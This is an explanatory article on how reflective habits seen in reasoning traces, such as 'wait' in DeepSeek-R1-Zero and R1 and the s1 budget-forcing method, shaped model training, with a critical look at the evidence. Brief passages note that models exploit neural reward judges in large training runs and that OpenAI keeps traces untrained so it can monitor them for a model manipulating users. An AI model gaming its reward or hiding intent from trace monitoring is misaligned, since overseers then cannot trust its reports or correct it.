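# How Behaviors Seen in Reasoning Traces Shaped the Training of Reasoning Models

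## Background: how reasoning models are trained and how their traces are read

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Traces are ordinary text that people can read, and since early 2025 many changes to the training of these models have begun with something a researcher noticed while reading one. For example, some traces showed a model going back to recheck a step, and developers looked for ways to encourage this. They also looked for ways to shorten traces that ran on for pages after the model had its answer. Researchers have disagreed throughout about whether the visible habits cause better reasoning or only accompany it, and about how much an observer can still learn from a trace once training has shaped it.

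DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked it how many bolts of fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model restated the problem, halved 2, added, and got 3. Then it wrote "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", reread the phrase "half that much", got 3 again, considered and rejected other readings of the phrase, and answered 3. Researchers use the term "reflection" for passages like this, in which a model reconsiders something it has already written.

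### From base model to reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software running it picks one. Everything in a trace becomes input for what follows, which is why writing out intermediate steps can help. For example, once the model has written a subtotal, it can use that number in later steps.

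Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model still learns something about reasoning from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

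Developers then have two main tools. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses, adjusting its parameters to make each successive token of the response more probable. If the responses contain traces, the model learns their style as well as their content. DeepSeek's researchers noted that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. Distillation avoids this problem by fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, using about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning samples.

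The other tool, reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own attempts at a problem. The model generates several complete attempts, called rollouts, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For math problems, DeepSeek's program compared the answer with a reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran tests. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge reasoning problems because it had observed that models find ways to exploit such judges in large training runs.

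### What the reward can strengthen

The score still has to become an instruction to the model: how much more, or less, probable should each rollout be? Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward a response would earn, and compared the actual reward with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

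$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the first and last rollouts and lowers that of the middle two.

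A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when correct rollouts are rarer. With one correct rollout in four, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards such groups in its training recipe. Groups in practice are larger than four. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step.

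The full GRPO objective also caps the size of each update and keeps the model near a reference copy of itself. The original version also divides by the length of the response, which drew criticism in March 2025. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives the same formula for the advantage, with the same rewards of 0 and 1.

The formula doesn't depend on the wording of the trace. GRPO with outcome rewards also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out. Suppose the first and fourth rollouts above both contain the sentence "Wait, let me check that". In the first, the check catches an arithmetic slip. In the fourth, it follows a correct answer and changes nothing. Both sentences get an advantage of +1. If the second rollout contains a careful and accurate check but goes wrong three lines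 later, that check gets −1. Over many thousands of rollouts, a habit that helps should appear more often in correct ones and so become more common. But a habit that merely tends to appear in the same rollouts also becomes more common, so the increase alone doesn't show which habit helps.

The reward signal also can't create a behavior from nothing. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) write in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". But a behavior that appears in one rollout in a thousand can become common if those rollouts succeed often enough. The model then samples its next attempts from a changed distribution, where new combinations of behaviors become likely.

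DeepSeek also rewarded some features of the trace itself. A format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, without assessing the reasoning. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek added a language consistency reward when training R1, based on the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable but slightly lowered coding scores. Neither reward depended on whether the model checked its work or changed its approach.

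### Before 2025: STaR, Stream of Search and o1

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates the term "reasoning model". *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a 6-billion-parameter model and about ten worked examples. The model wrote a short rationale and an answer for each question in a large set. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to it, and trained on that rationale with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly.

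Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR is close to reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, because keeping only rationales that lead to correct answers amounts to a policy gradient in which the others contribute zero. On the four rollouts above, STaR would keep the first and last and ignore the middle two, whereas GRPO would make the middle two less likely. Like any outcome reward, STaR's filter ignores wording. Its designers assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those that don't. This is reasonable on average but false in many individual cases, particularly on multiple-choice tests, where a poor argument can still lead to the right answer.

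Two years later, a Stanford-led group studied what happens when the training text includes mistakes. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through one search with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but this leaves the 3 unused, and combining 3 with 10 gives 13 or 7. It then returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads with the 5 to 11 or 1. It returns to the start again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. A stream of search records all these steps, including the dead ends, as one string of text. Researchers use the term "backtracking" for abandoning a failing approach to try another.

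The group generated 500,000 such searches with simple hand-written algorithms and trained a small model on them from scratch. Only about 57% of the searches found a solution. They trained a second model of the same size on the shortest correct path for each of the 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%. The searching model probably did better partly because it could try many candidates in one response, while the other committed to a single path. Gandhi and colleagues then improved the searching model by another 5 or 6 percentage points, using STaR and, separately, a reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches. The researchers had decided that backtracking was worth teaching and written algorithms to demonstrate it before anyone had observed it in a model's spontaneous output.

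OpenAI brought long traces to a wide public on September 12, 2024, with its o1 model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when one wasn't working. Outsiders had little means of checking this because OpenAI published only a few chosen traces from a preview version and otherwise showed users a model-written summary. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison found it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

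OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the traces, including competitive advantage and monitoring. The company hoped to watch the traces for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user. It argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so developers must not train the trace itself to comply with policies or please users. But it also didn't want to show unpolished traces to the public.

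Models with downloadable weights ended the shortage of reasoning traces, because anyone who runs such a model can see every token it produces. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Marjanović and colleagues describe R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its traces.

### Three ways of reading a trace

The most direct method is to read traces by eye. Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces this way and found that the model usually defines the problem, works through to a first answer, reconsiders it one or more times, and then settles on a final answer. Close reading can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it is slow, and the passages that strike a reader and end up in papers may not be typical.

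A human-sounding voice adds to the risk. R1 writes "I" and "wait" partly because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on conversational traces before its main reinforcement learning. Human annotators rewrote earlier traces in this style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign of human-like intelligence.

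Counting words scales better. A researcher lists words that tend to open a reflective passage, and a program counts them over thousands of traces. Choosing the words is difficult. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) included "wait", which accounted for about 97.2% of the reflection its list detected in DeepSeek-R1 outputs. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives in the output of base models, and relied on rarer terms such as "recheck" and "think again". The same trace could therefore count as reflective under one list but not the other. Even the stricter list wrongly flagged a response that proposed to "increase *k* and check again", where the phrase describes an ordinary trial of successive values. Vocabulary also varies by model family (Llama models tend to use "think again", Qwen2.5 models "check again" and several others),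 so a list made for one family undercounts reflection in another. Longer traces also contain more of nearly every word, so a rising raw count is hard to interpret when length is rising too.

The remaining method uses another language model to label the traces. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find four behaviors in Countdown traces: backtracking, verification (checking a result), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into intermediate targets), and backward chaining (working from the desired result back to the given numbers). A labeling model can recognize a check that contains none of the listed words, but it can also mistakenly label something as a check. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, GPT-4o-mini labeled a response as reflective when it was simply working through the problem in the usual way. The response looked for the largest multiple of 3 and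 4 below 500 by trying 496, finding that 3 doesn't divide it, and moving on to 492. The instructions may have contributed to this label, since they told the model to mark a response as reflective if it showed any form of reflection.

Combining methods helps somewhat. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* cross-checked keywords against labels, *ReflCtrl* (2025) used a labeling model to validate its keywords, and Marjanović and colleagues inspected the labels that GPT-4o had put on 400 traces. But all these methods depend on what the model writes down. When Gandhi and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, it at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. A keyword count would show verification declining, although the model was still testing candidates and solving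 more problems than before.

### The AIME 2024 test

Claims that a reasoning habit helps usually rest on a benchmark score, and for reasoning models in 2025 the benchmark was very often AIME 2024. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, or 11.1 problems out of 15.

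AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if a model tries each one once, a single extra correct answer raises its score by 3.3 percentage points. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports scores of 16.7, 26.7 and 43.3 for 7-billion-parameter models, which correspond to 5, 8 and 13 problems solved. Scores also vary between runs because tokens are sampled at random. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be about 9 points. DeepSeek had its models try each AIME problem 64 times and averaged the results, which removes most of that noise. Averaging doesn't make the test any broader, though, and a three-point gain on AIME 2024 may only mean that the model has learned to solve one more problem.

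## January 2025: reflection appears in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On AIME 2024, which DeepSeek used to track R1-Zero's progress, the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, averaged 15.6%. After 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero averaged 77.9%, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on any examples of reasoning. (The January 2025 version of the paper gave 71.0%; the 77.9% figure comes from a later revision.) The model's traces had also grown from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and now contained passages in which it stopped, re-evaluated what it had written, and started again.

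### How DeepSeek ran the experiment

DeepSeek sampled 512 rollouts at every step, or about 5.3 million over the run. Training took a little over eight days on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek used GRPO with only two rewards, for accuracy and format. The prompt described an assistant that first thinks about the problem and then answers. It included no request to check the work and no advice on solving problems.

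The researchers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they left the content of the model's reasoning open so they could watch it develop on its own, which a prompt requiring reflection would have prevented. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's researchers suspected this could limit the model to human ways of reasoning when better ones might exist.

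This design makes R1-Zero unusually informative about where reflection comes from. A model fine-tuned on reflective traces may write "wait" simply because the traces did. R1-Zero had no such traces to copy after pretraining, so the habit had to come from pretraining, from the reward, or from both. (V3-Base already reflects occasionally, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* later found.)

R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to 5, it soon reached 90–95% on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there. On level 5 it rose from about 55% to about 90%.

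The choice of base model mattered. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. In these early experiments, only models of 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for the journal Nature, gave one likely reason in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*: the method only works if the base model already guesses right some of the time.

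### The "aha moment"

The most famous evidence of reflection in R1-Zero is a single trace from a partly trained version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

where $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again, and arrives at $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", proposes to reevaluate step by step, and goes back to the original equation.

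In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers presented the reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by reconsidering its first approach. They called it an "aha moment" for themselves as well as for the model, and wrote of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

The algebra is less impressive. The equation that the model abandoned was correct, and it factors:

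$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$$

Only one of the quartic's four roots, $x = (\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$, satisfies the original equation, so it is the answer. To find it, the model only had to factor the quartic and check the roots. Instead, it squares both sides exactly as it did the first time, and the excerpt DeepSeek published ends as the model considers squaring again. The excerpt shows the model reconsidering but not finding a mistake or a better method, though it may have done either later in the trace.

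A model can also correct itself without this kind of exclamation. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication by Xie and colleagues in which the model developed complex self-correction but never adopted the humanlike tone.

### Counting reflective words

One trace can't establish a trend, and the January version of the paper had no count of reflective language. The revised version added a count. Three experts each suggested words that signal reflection, and the researchers merged these into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". During training, the number of these words rose to between five and seven times its starting level.

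The researchers separately plotted how often R1-Zero used the word "wait". The model almost never used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. They concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages, and the revised paper links the aha moment to this late increase.

The overall count is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted it for length, and if these words appeared at a constant rate, a response ten times as long would contain about ten times as many. Several of the words also have ordinary mathematical uses that don't involve reconsidering anything, as in "evaluate an integral" or "estimate an error".

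Longer responses are a less convincing explanation for the surge in "wait", because the model had hardly used the word before. But the timing of the surge makes it hard to interpret. It began at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

The new limit could plausibly have caused the increased use of "wait". Under the old limit, a rollout that reached the limit before giving an answer received no accuracy reward, however good its reasoning was. Once the limit doubled, some of these long rollouts could finish. If their answers were correct, GRPO would have made everything in them more probable, including "wait". DeepSeek could have tested this by continuing a copy of the run under the old limit, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The new limit can't explain the occasional uses of "wait"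 between steps 4,000 and 7,000, which came before the change.

*SRPO* (2025) reports a similar rise. The researchers counted responses containing at least one phrase from a list that included "wait", "but", "recheck" and "another way", and were surprised to find that these responses became more frequent during training. This measure is also sensitive to response length.

Neither count distinguishes checks that catch errors from checks that the model writes out of habit, and neither does an outcome reward. Kambhampati told Science News that it was strange to train a model with such a reward and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

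### How R1-Zero's traces shaped R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. They mixed languages and often lacked formatting, and the summary after a trace contained only the final answer. DeepSeek wanted to release a model people would enjoy using, so it edited the traces and used them to train R1.

The researchers gathered thousands of prompts and sampled several R1-Zero attempts at each. They kept the attempts that reached the correct answer in a readable format, using automatic rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning chat model, then rewrote the reasoning in a tidier, conversational style, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and summarized the solution. People checked these versions before DeepSeek used them. DeepSeek called the resulting examples cold-start data because fine-tuning on them avoided the instability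 of starting the next round of reinforcement learning from the raw base model.

The editing affected how the traces reasoned as well as how readable they were. The researchers preferred traces that begin by working out what the problem is asking and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification along the way. They had also experimented with prompting models directly to reflect and verify in their answers. DeepSeek had seen reflection appear in R1-Zero without asking for it, and now deliberately put it into the training data for R1. Moonshot AI also chose behaviors to teach before reinforcement learning when it trained Kimi k1.5, released the same month.

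R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. R1 writes "I" more often, a product decision DeepSeek made because it believed that users find this more intuitive and engaging. The researchers acknowledged that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1-Zero's raw traces might have potential that human preferences about reasoning would limit.

For this reason, Marjanović and colleagues caution against treating R1's humanlike patterns as purely spontaneous. How often "wait" appears in R1's traces depends partly on what DeepSeek's editors liked.

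After fine-tuning on only the edited cold-start traces, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero. On a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%.

R1 improved much more in other areas. On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 17.1% for R1-Zero to 23.2% after the cold start and 34.4% for the finished model. On a test of following precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 83.3%. These later gains also reflect a much larger round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning, so they can't be attributed to the cold-start traces alone.

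### Rewarding a consistent language

Mixed languages reappeared when DeepSeek resumed reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts came in several languages. The researchers responded with the language consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

For example, if 100 words of a 1,000-word trace for an English question are in Chinese, the trace earns 0.9. DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the accuracy reward. Since a correct answer earned 1 and the language reward could not exceed 1, a wrong answer with a trace entirely in English could never outscore a correct answer with a mixed-language trace.

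The language reward can still have a large effect, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same problem. Suppose all four rollouts for a problem are correct, but two are entirely in English and two are 90% in English. Their total rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The mixed-language traces are penalized as strongly as if their answers had been wrong. With the accuracy reward alone, all four advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from this group.

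DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that it had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning continued. The reward prevented this with little effect on math performance, but it slightly reduced coding performance, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. The increase in language mixing without the reward suggests that training for correct answers alone can make traces gradually harder for people to read.

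In R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek judged helpfulness by scoring only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It judged harmlessness by scoring the reasoning as well, which put another kind of pressure on the traces, one that OpenAI had argued against.

### How the habits spread to smaller models

Partway through R1's training, DeepSeek produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples it used to train its distilled models. It sampled several responses to each prompt from the partly trained model, kept the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. DeepSeek also used these samples to fine-tune R1 before the last round of reinforcement learning. The math samples averaged about 6,100 tokens.

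Two samples that DeepSeek published show what the smaller models learned to imitate. In the first, a math problem, the model derives a short formula and writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." It rechecks the derivation, finds nothing wrong, and continues to the correct answer. In the second, a simple programming exercise about storing words and their definitions, the model writes "Wait" three times to consider capital letters, quotation marks and unusual inputs, and each time leaves its solution unchanged. Two samples can't show how common such checks are in the dataset, but a model fine-tuned on these samples would learn to write "wait" whether or not anything needed fixing.

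R1's own traces contain more extreme cases of reconsideration. Marjanović and colleagues asked it how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. Then it tried fixing one of the three in place and got 240, because it had counted only the arrangements with that person in the middle of the group. It kept returning to this calculation, and many rounds later another variation gave it 480, which is also wrong.

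Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated return to the same ideas "rumination". They found that R1's longer reconsiderations usually explore a new approach and occur mostly early in a trace. Shorter ones tend to repeat earlier reasoning or abandon a new idea before finishing it. As math problems got harder, R1 repeated more of its own five-word sequences. They thought some rumination might be a useful form of verification, but too much was inefficient and sometimes made the answer worse.

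The distilled models still gained a lot from imitating these traces. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable general-purpose model. DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.0%, while fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples raised it to 72.6%. The comparison strongly supports distillation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because the traces also contain the larger model's mathematical knowledge and choice of methods.

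Distillation gave researchers a cheap way to obtain models that reflect. *Understanding Aha Moments* uses the distilled models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters as its "aha" models, since they keep some of R1's characteristics, and compares them with counterparts that lack those characteristics. Researchers could also generate more traces from R1. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

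### What peer review changed

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on September 17, 2025. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by describing the model in less humanlike terms and adding details about its training data and safety. The paper kept the aha moment, but readers could now compare it with the word counts and a much fuller account of how people had edited R1's traces.

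The reviewers and DeepSeek also discussed whether R1 had learned to reason from OpenAI's models. This matters for R1-Zero too, because a model that had seen o1 traces in pretraining might have reproduced their reflection instead of developing its own. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its pretraining data would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't learned from such examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could work without them.

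The dates support DeepSeek's account. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with small models had failed, and this one may have improved because it specialized in mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that was never trained on o1's traces, but it is weaker evidence about reflection, because DeepSeek reported the model's scores and not how often it reconsidered its work.

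## From January 2025: adding "Wait" and other changes made while the model is answering

DeepSeek influenced how often R1 wrote "wait" by editing R1's training traces. At the end of January 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) inserted the word directly. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, software prevented it from stopping and added "Wait" to the trace, and the model continued from there. This turned a behavior people had seen in traces into a control for how long a model reasons, without reinforcement learning or any other change to the model's parameters.

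### How budget forcing works

The researchers first needed a model that writes long traces. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from math and science, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model to generate a trace and an answer for each. They narrowed these to 1,000, mainly by removing questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve and by sampling across 50 subject areas with a preference for long traces. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and produced s1-32B. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, but the researchers kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Priming experiments with incorrect solutions soon tested this choice directly.

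When s1-32B finishes reasoning, it produces an end-of-thinking marker and then writes its answer. Budget forcing uses this marker to control the length of the trace. To shorten a trace, the software appends the marker once the trace reaches a token limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from what it has worked out so far. To lengthen a trace, the software prevents the model from producing the marker and appends "Wait" instead. The model then has to continue from "Wait", and a likely continuation is to reconsider what came before.

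In the paper's example, the model is asked to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but skips one of the last two r's, counts 2, and tries to stop. After the software appends "Wait", the model rereads the question, spells the word out as r-a-s-p-b-e-r-r-y, and counts 3. The inserted word contained no hint about the mistake, since the software would have added it after a correct answer too. It only made the model redo the work, and the second attempt happened to be right.

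### What the s1 experiments found

Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length on AIME 2024. They ran each method at several settings and defined three measures:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{k}{n}$$

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{f(t_j)-f(t_i)}{t_j-t_i}$$

$$\text{Performance} = \max_i f(t_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, ordered from shortest to longest, and $k$ is the number that stay within the chosen limits. Run $i$ uses $t_i$ thinking tokens and has accuracy $f(t_i)$. Scaling is the average slope between pairs of runs, so it is positive if accuracy tends to rise with length. Performance is the highest accuracy of any run.

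| Way of controlling length | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until a trace fits the limit | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Token limits stated in the prompt worked badly because the model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after being trained to. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps. A prompt to think briefly or at length gave the steepest slope, but that figure comes from only two runs. Budget forcing scores 100% on control because the software enforces the limit.

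Surprisingly, resampling had a negative slope. When the researchers sampled traces until one fit the length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggested that in short traces the model tends to be on the right track from the start, while long traces contain mistakes it has to backtrack from. If so, backtracking can help the model recover from a mistake even if it is more common in wrong answers.

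With budget forcing, s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 92.6% to 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it rose from 56.6% to 59.6%.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of word mattered. They stopped the model from ending its trace twice, each time appending "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing. On AIME 2024, "Wait" scored 53.3% and the other three options scored 50.0%, the same as without any intervention. The only evidence for "Wait" over the other words is therefore a difference of one problem. On GPQA Diamond, all three words scored 59.6%, compared with 57.6% without intervention and 55.1% when the researchers stopped the model from ending its trace but appended nothing. This is slightly better evidence that adding a word helps,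 though the gap between 59.6% and 55.1% is only nine questions.

The gains on AIME 2024 flattened out at six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

### Does "Wait" raise the best score a model can reach?

The s1 graphs of accuracy against reasoning length combine runs that cut traces short with runs that extended them. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, July 2025) separated the two on AIME 2024 and concluded that most of the upward curve came from cutting traces short.

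Wu began with a length limit that each model rarely exceeded and then lowered it in steps. Accuracy fell with the limit in all four models, including two Qwen2.5 models that had not been fine-tuned on long traces. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so a lower limit interrupts more of them. Accuracy can therefore rise with the limit even if extra reasoning never takes the model beyond its normal score. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose best performance improved as its traces grew during reinforcement learning.

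Extending traces gave erratic results. s1's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Of two problems, it solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. Wu illustrates this with a simpler question, whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first chooses 9.11, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after another, wrongly claiming that its whole-number part is larger. Without the answer key, nobody would know when to stop adding "Wait".

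Most answers didn't change. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% before and after two insertions of "Wait", and the first insertion left 98.9% of its answers the same. In 55.6% of cases, it responded to the second "Wait" by repeating word for word what it had written after the first. DeepSeek-V3 did this 86.7% of the time, often after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Accuracy rose slightly in the other models, by 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

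These figures test budget forcing imperfectly. For every model except s1, Wu added "Wait" to the output and sent the whole conversation back to the model, which may have encouraged repetition. The evidence on s1 comes from outputs its developers had published, and it rests on changed answers to a few problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues had already reported the flattening and the loops. They also noted that a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) limits how long a trace can grow, and that shortening traces is more predictable than extending them. They suggested varying the inserted word, penalizing repetition, or sampling more randomly. Wu tried the last two. A repetition penalty did little, because the models repeated whole responses rather than single sentences. More random sampling reduced the repetition but cut the initial accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct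 from 13.3% to zero.

Later tests of forced extension have mostly been discouraging. *s1* had left open whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would benefit more. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning with rollouts capped at about 4,000 tokens. They removed the model's end marker and answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Before the capped training, the same model had scored about 30 points higher on AIME with that limit. Appending "Wait" made the trained model write more but didn't restore the longer reasoning it had lost.

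Forcing distilled models to continue can make them do worse. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forced continuation lengthened the traces of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily. The paper attributes this to the models already checking their work, so that more prompting leads them to second-guess useful partial results. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports little change in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and some harm in a 70-billion-parameter one.

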